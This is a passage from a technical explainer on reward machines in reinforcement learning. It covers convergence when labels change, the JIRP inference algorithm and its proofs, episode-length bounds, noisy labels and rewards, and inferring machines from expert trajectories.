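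The simulation of coloured balls bouncing in a box, which Parac and colleagues also used, is a changing world of this kind. The agent observes the balls' relative positions and velocities, so the labels remain a fixed function of the observation as long as the observation always lists the balls in the same order.

The convergence theorem fails if the agent can't observe where the coffee machine is. Suppose it is in room A on half of all days and in room B on the rest, and the agent starts in the corridor between them. A policy that picks one action for each pair of square and machine state might go to A first. If there is no coffee there, the agent returns to the corridor in the same square and machine state as at the start, so the policy sends it back to A. The agent therefore delivers coffee on only half of all days. Adding a machine state for "A is empty" solves the problem, provided the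 labels show when the agent has checked room A.

A change in the labelling function is different, because the same complete situation gets a new label. The company might decide that another room now counts as "the office", or a camera might deteriorate until its classifier mistakes tea for coffee. Adding the positions of objects to the state does not help, because no object has moved. Adding the current version of the labelling function would help if the agent could observe it. But the exploration condition would then require every version to recur infinitely often, and a version that applies only once provides limited data.

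If the labelling function changes once and then stays fixed, tabular Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy for the new labels, because convergence doesn't depend on the initial table and the remaining learning rates still add up to infinity. But adjusting can take a long time if the learning rate is 1/k on the k-th visit, which weights all past targets equally. After 1,000 visits under the old labels, it takes another 9,000 to reduce the weight of the old data to 10 per cent. A constant rate of 0.5 reduces it to about 6 per cent in four visits, but the estimates then keep fluctuating if outcomes are random. If the labels never stop changing, the estimates may have no fixed values to converge to.

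Measured success probabilities also become outdated when the labels they depend on change. If "the office" now means another room, the old success rate for going from the coffee to the office is no longer a reliable estimate, and the designer has to retrain and retest that policy. The success rate measured for getting coffee remains valid because neither the coffee squares nor the decorations have changed. With a single policy trained on the whole task, the designer would have to test the entire delivery again.

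## When the machine itself must be inferred

The convergence theorem for CRM assumes that a designer has written the reward machine. If nobody has, the agent can infer one from the labels and rewards it observes while it learns. Learning can still converge to an optimal policy, but the proof also assumes that episodes are long enough to expose every mistake in the inferred machine.

### Learning from contradictions

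Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm called JIRP, which works as follows:

1. Start with a guess, the hypothesis machine, and a table of Q-values for each of its states.
2. Run an episode of QRM. Update the current machine state with the reward the agent received, and the other machine states with the rewards the hypothesis predicts.
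3. If the hypothesis predicted every reward correctly, repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise, store the episode's labels and rewards, and compute the smallest machine that reproduces all stored episodes.
5. Carry over Q-values where possible and return to step 2.

Suppose the first hypothesis has one state and always predicts 0. Ignoring decorations, learning the coffee task from (4, 6) might go like this:

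| Hypothesis | Episode that contradicts it | Smallest machines that fit all stored episodes |
|---|---|---|
| There is never a reward | Coffee, two empty squares, office: reward 1 | One state: the office always gives 1 |
| The office always gives 1 | One empty square, office: reward 0 | Two states: the office gives 1 after coffee, or after an even number of empty squares |

Both two-state machines fit the data, so JIRP may pick the wrong one. The mistake can last a while, because a route from (4, 6) to the office that avoids walls and other marked squares always crosses an odd number of empty squares. If the agent walks into a wall once on the way, it gets an extra empty label, and the missing reward then shows that the machine is wrong.

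Some Q-values remain useful after the machine changes. Xu and colleagues prove that two machine states have the same optimal Q-values if they give the same rewards for every future sequence of labels. In the example, "carrying coffee" can be equivalent in this sense to the old machine's only state, where reaching the office always gave a reward of 1. The agent can then reuse what it has learned about the way to the office.

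Finding the smallest machine is the step that takes the most computation, and deciding whether any machine of a given size fits the data is NP-complete. JIRP can express this question as a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a solution, first for one state, then for two, and so on. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used a faster heuristic that starts with one state for every observed prefix and merges states as long as the result still fits the data. The resulting machine may not be the smallest, and the convergence guarantee no longer applies.

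### Why a wrong machine cannot last

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues states that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if the episodes are long enough. The argument has five steps:

1. The agent always takes some random actions, so every possible label sequence that fits in an episode eventually occurs.
2. Each new hypothesis fits all stored episodes, so JIRP never returns to a machine it has rejected.
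3. The true machine also fits them. If it has k states, the smallest machine that fits never has more than k.
4. There are finitely many machines with at most k states, so the hypothesis eventually stops changing.
5. If the final hypothesis were wrong about some possible label sequence, it would also be wrong about one that fits in an episode. The agent would eventually encounter that sequence and reject the hypothesis, which contradicts step 4.

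From then on, JIRP is ordinary QRM with a correct machine. Step 3 requires the smallest machine because the algorithm could otherwise keep adding states to memorise each new episode. Step 4 also requires the algorithm to choose outputs from a finite set, such as the rewards seen so far.

The theorem doesn't give a useful limit on how long this takes. With three states, four labels and two possible rewards, there are 6¹² possible machines, about 2.2 billion. If 30% of actions are random and there are four directions, the proof guarantees only that a given sequence of 20 moves has a probability of at least (0.3/4)²⁰ per episode, about 3 × 10⁻²³. JIRP also doesn't detect when its machine has become final.

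The environment may be random, but the labels must be correct and the same label sequence must always earn the same rewards.

### Why an equivalent machine is enough

JIRP recovers the true machine only up to equivalence on label sequences that can occur in the environment, so its final machine may differ from the true one. For example, if no square has both coffee and the office, JIRP never observes how the true machine responds to the label {c, o}, and the inferred machine's response to that label is arbitrary. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, in which a car had to obey right-of-way rules, JIRP inferred a machine that differed from the true one but was equivalent in this sense.

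This is enough to preserve the optimal policy, because every trajectory the agent can produce earns the same rewards under both machines, and so every policy has the same expected return. It is no longer enough if someone reuses the machine in a building where coffee is served in the office, since {c, o} can then occur.

### How long an episode must be

In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) extend JIRP to uncertain labels and keep its condition on episode length. For m environment states and k machine states, an episode must last at least

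2<sup>m+1</sup> · (k + 1) − 1 steps.

The exponential comes from treating the environment as an automaton that reads labels. Several squares can have the same label, so after a sequence of labels the agent could be in any of a set of squares, and there are up to 2<sup>m</sup> such sets. Combining these sets with a reward machine, plus one extra state for wrong rewards, gives an automaton with up to 2<sup>m</sup>(k + 1) states. Two automata that disagree must disagree on some sequence shorter than their combined number of states, which gives the formula.

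For ten environment states and three machine states, the condition requires episodes of 8,191 steps. For 100 environment states, it requires about 10³¹ steps. At a million steps per second, one episode would take over 20 million times the age of the universe. The condition therefore proves that some finite episode length is enough, but it does not help in choosing a practical one.

Running the true machine and the hypothesis side by side gives a much smaller bound. At each step, the combined state consists of one environment state and two machine states, so there are at most m·k² combined states. If a trajectory visits the same combined state twice before the hypothesis makes a wrong prediction, cutting out the loop gives a shorter trajectory to the same wrong prediction. The shortest trajectory to a wrong prediction therefore has at most m·k² steps, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

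| Environment states (with k = 3) | Published condition | m·k² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,191 | 90 |
| 100 | 1.0 × 10³¹ | 900 |
| 108 (office) | 2.6 × 10³³ | 972 |
| 441 (21 × 21 grid) | 4.5 × 10¹³³ | 3,969 |

The experiments used far shorter episodes than the published condition requires. Xu and colleagues limited episodes to between 100 and 1,000 steps, and JIRP reached optimal policies within 100,000 to 400,000 training steps in total. Verginis and colleagues used limits of 400 to 2,000 steps. Their hardest task had five stages on a 12-by-9 grid, so even the smaller bound is at least 108 × 5² = 2,700 steps. The algorithm still learned the task with a limit of 400, in a median of 1.2 to 1.8 million training steps depending on the detector. Both bounds are for the worst case, but a short trajectory is usually enough to produce a contradiction in these tasks.

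An episode can still be too short. If the coffee is 60 steps away and the office another 60, an agent limited to 100 steps per episode never sees a reward, so it never refutes the hypothesis that no reward exists.

### Labels that become exactly right

Verginis and colleagues also assume that the estimated labels match the true ones on every square after finitely many episodes. Their algorithm keeps a probability for each proposition on each square, updates it after every detector reading, and applies a threshold of one half. If these probabilities change noticeably, the algorithm discards the machine, the Q-values and the stored episodes, and starts again.

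A single wrong label can make it impossible to infer a reward machine. In one published example, the grid has two rows of five squares. The coffee is on the second square of the top row and the office is on the fourth square of the bottom row, with obstacles on the two squares to the left of the office. Suppose the detector wrongly reports another obstacle on the square above the office. After collecting coffee, the agent can reach the office by moving right twice and then down, which is allowed, or by moving right, down and right, which crosses a real obstacle. Both routes produce the labels "nothing, obstacle, office", but only the first earns a reward, so no reward machine of any size fits both.

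Other errors are harmless. If the task is to bring either coffee or water, a detector that labels water as coffee doesn't change any reward.

Whether the estimated labels converge to the true ones depends on the detector. Verginis and colleagues plot the estimates for randomly chosen error rates but do not prove convergence, which follows from the law of large numbers under suitable assumptions. Each reading multiplies the odds of a proposition by how much likelier that reading is if the proposition is true than if it is false. If the errors are independent and their rates are known, the odds tend to infinity for true propositions and to zero for false ones, provided the agent keeps getting readings for every square. In the simulations, a detector that was always wrong worked as well as a perfect one, because the algorithm was given the error rates and could reverse the readings. But a classifier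 that repeats the same mistake on the same square would keep raising the estimated probability of a wrong label. Verginis and colleagues leave the case where true labels change over time to future work.

The experiments used 75 house floor plans, with the task of visiting a bedroom or office and then the kitchen. With each of four detector models, the algorithm inferred a machine in all 75 houses, and the median number of steps to learn the task ranged from 40,000 to 49,000 across the detectors. When the algorithm started with random labels and never updated them, inference took unreasonably long in 12 houses, and the median in the other 63 was about 190,000 steps. The solver also limits the method, since machines with more than seven states took too long to infer even with good labels.

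Parac and colleagues allow the labels to stay imperfect. They sample several possible label sequences from each noisy episode and search for a machine, balancing its simplicity against penalties for the sequences it fails to explain. The method can therefore ignore a false detection, but it can also treat a rare, genuine contradiction as noise. Step 2 of the JIRP proof then no longer holds, because the method can select a machine it had already rejected.

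### Noisy rewards

JIRP also fails if the rewards are noisy. If delivering coffee earns a reward of 0.9 in one episode and 1.1 in another with the same label sequence, no ordinary reward machine fits both. When the label sequences differ slightly, the algorithm can still fit the noise by adding more and more states.

The method of Corazza and colleagues infers a stochastic reward machine, and requires a known limit ε on how far any reward can be from its mean. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the current hypothesis is that reaching the office always gives a mean reward of 1.1. A reward of 0.85 contradicts this, but if earlier rewards were no higher than 1.15, a mean of 1.0 fits them all, so the algorithm changes the mean and keeps the machine's structure. If the agent then reaches the office without coffee and receives a reward of 0, no single mean is within 0.2 of both 0 and 0.85. The structure must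 be wrong, so a solver computes a new machine.

The method also assumes that noise cannot hide a difference in means. If the ranges of two reward distributions fit together in an interval of width 2ε, their means must be equal. Rewards distributed uniformly on [0, 1] and on [0.1, 0.2] violate this assumption, because ε is 0.5 and both ranges fit between 0 and 1. The algorithm might merge the two cases and never find a contradiction, although comparing their means, 0.5 and 0.15, would reveal the difference. The method also excludes unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise.

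Under these assumptions and the same condition on episode length, the inferred machine converges to one with the correct expected rewards. The proof first shows that the algorithm never returns to a rejected structure, so the structure eventually stops changing. It then shows that the estimated means converge. As with a known stochastic machine, correct expected rewards are enough to determine the optimal policy.

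In a noisy mining task, the method reached the optimal policy while JIRP ran out of time inferring ever larger machines. An alternative that repeated each contradictory episode 20 times and averaged the rewards also worked, but more slowly. In a farming task with random outcomes, the alternative got stuck because the same episode too rarely occurred even five times.

### Inferring the machine from an expert's behaviour

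Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer both the machine and the labelling function without observing any labels or rewards. They need an expert who already maximises return plus a bonus for varied actions. They also assume they know the probability of each of the expert's actions after any sequence of states, and an upper limit u on the number of machine states. Their earlier paper, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), required known labels.

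The method compares pairs of histories that end on the same square. If an expert at (4, 6) tends to go left after one history and down after another, the two histories must leave the machine in different states, in this case "no coffee yet" and "carrying coffee". A SAT solver searches for a machine and a labelling that separate all such pairs. Shehab and colleagues use the same loop-cutting argument as in the bound above to prove that histories longer than m·u² states add no constraints.

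In a 4-by-4 grid where the expert patrolled four rooms in order, histories of length 256 are guaranteed to suffice if the machine has at most four states. In practice, length 9 was enough to recover the true machine and labelling up to the names of states and labels, which left 36 equivalent solutions. But even at this length there were over 414 million pairs of histories to separate, which took about 25 gigabytes to store. Shehab and colleagues therefore developed a version that queries the pairs on which the remaining candidates are most evenly split. It needed about 292,000 pairs and half the time, and 29 of 30 trials ended with only the 36 correct solutions.

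Renaming states and labels does not change the task. In general, however, the expert's behaviour determines the machine only up to policy equivalence, so different machines can lead to the same optimal behaviour in the environment where the expert acted. Any of them is enough to reproduce the expert's policy there, but they may lead to different behaviour in another environment. Shehab and colleagues also assume exact action probabilities, which in practice would have to be estimated from a finite number of demonstrations.
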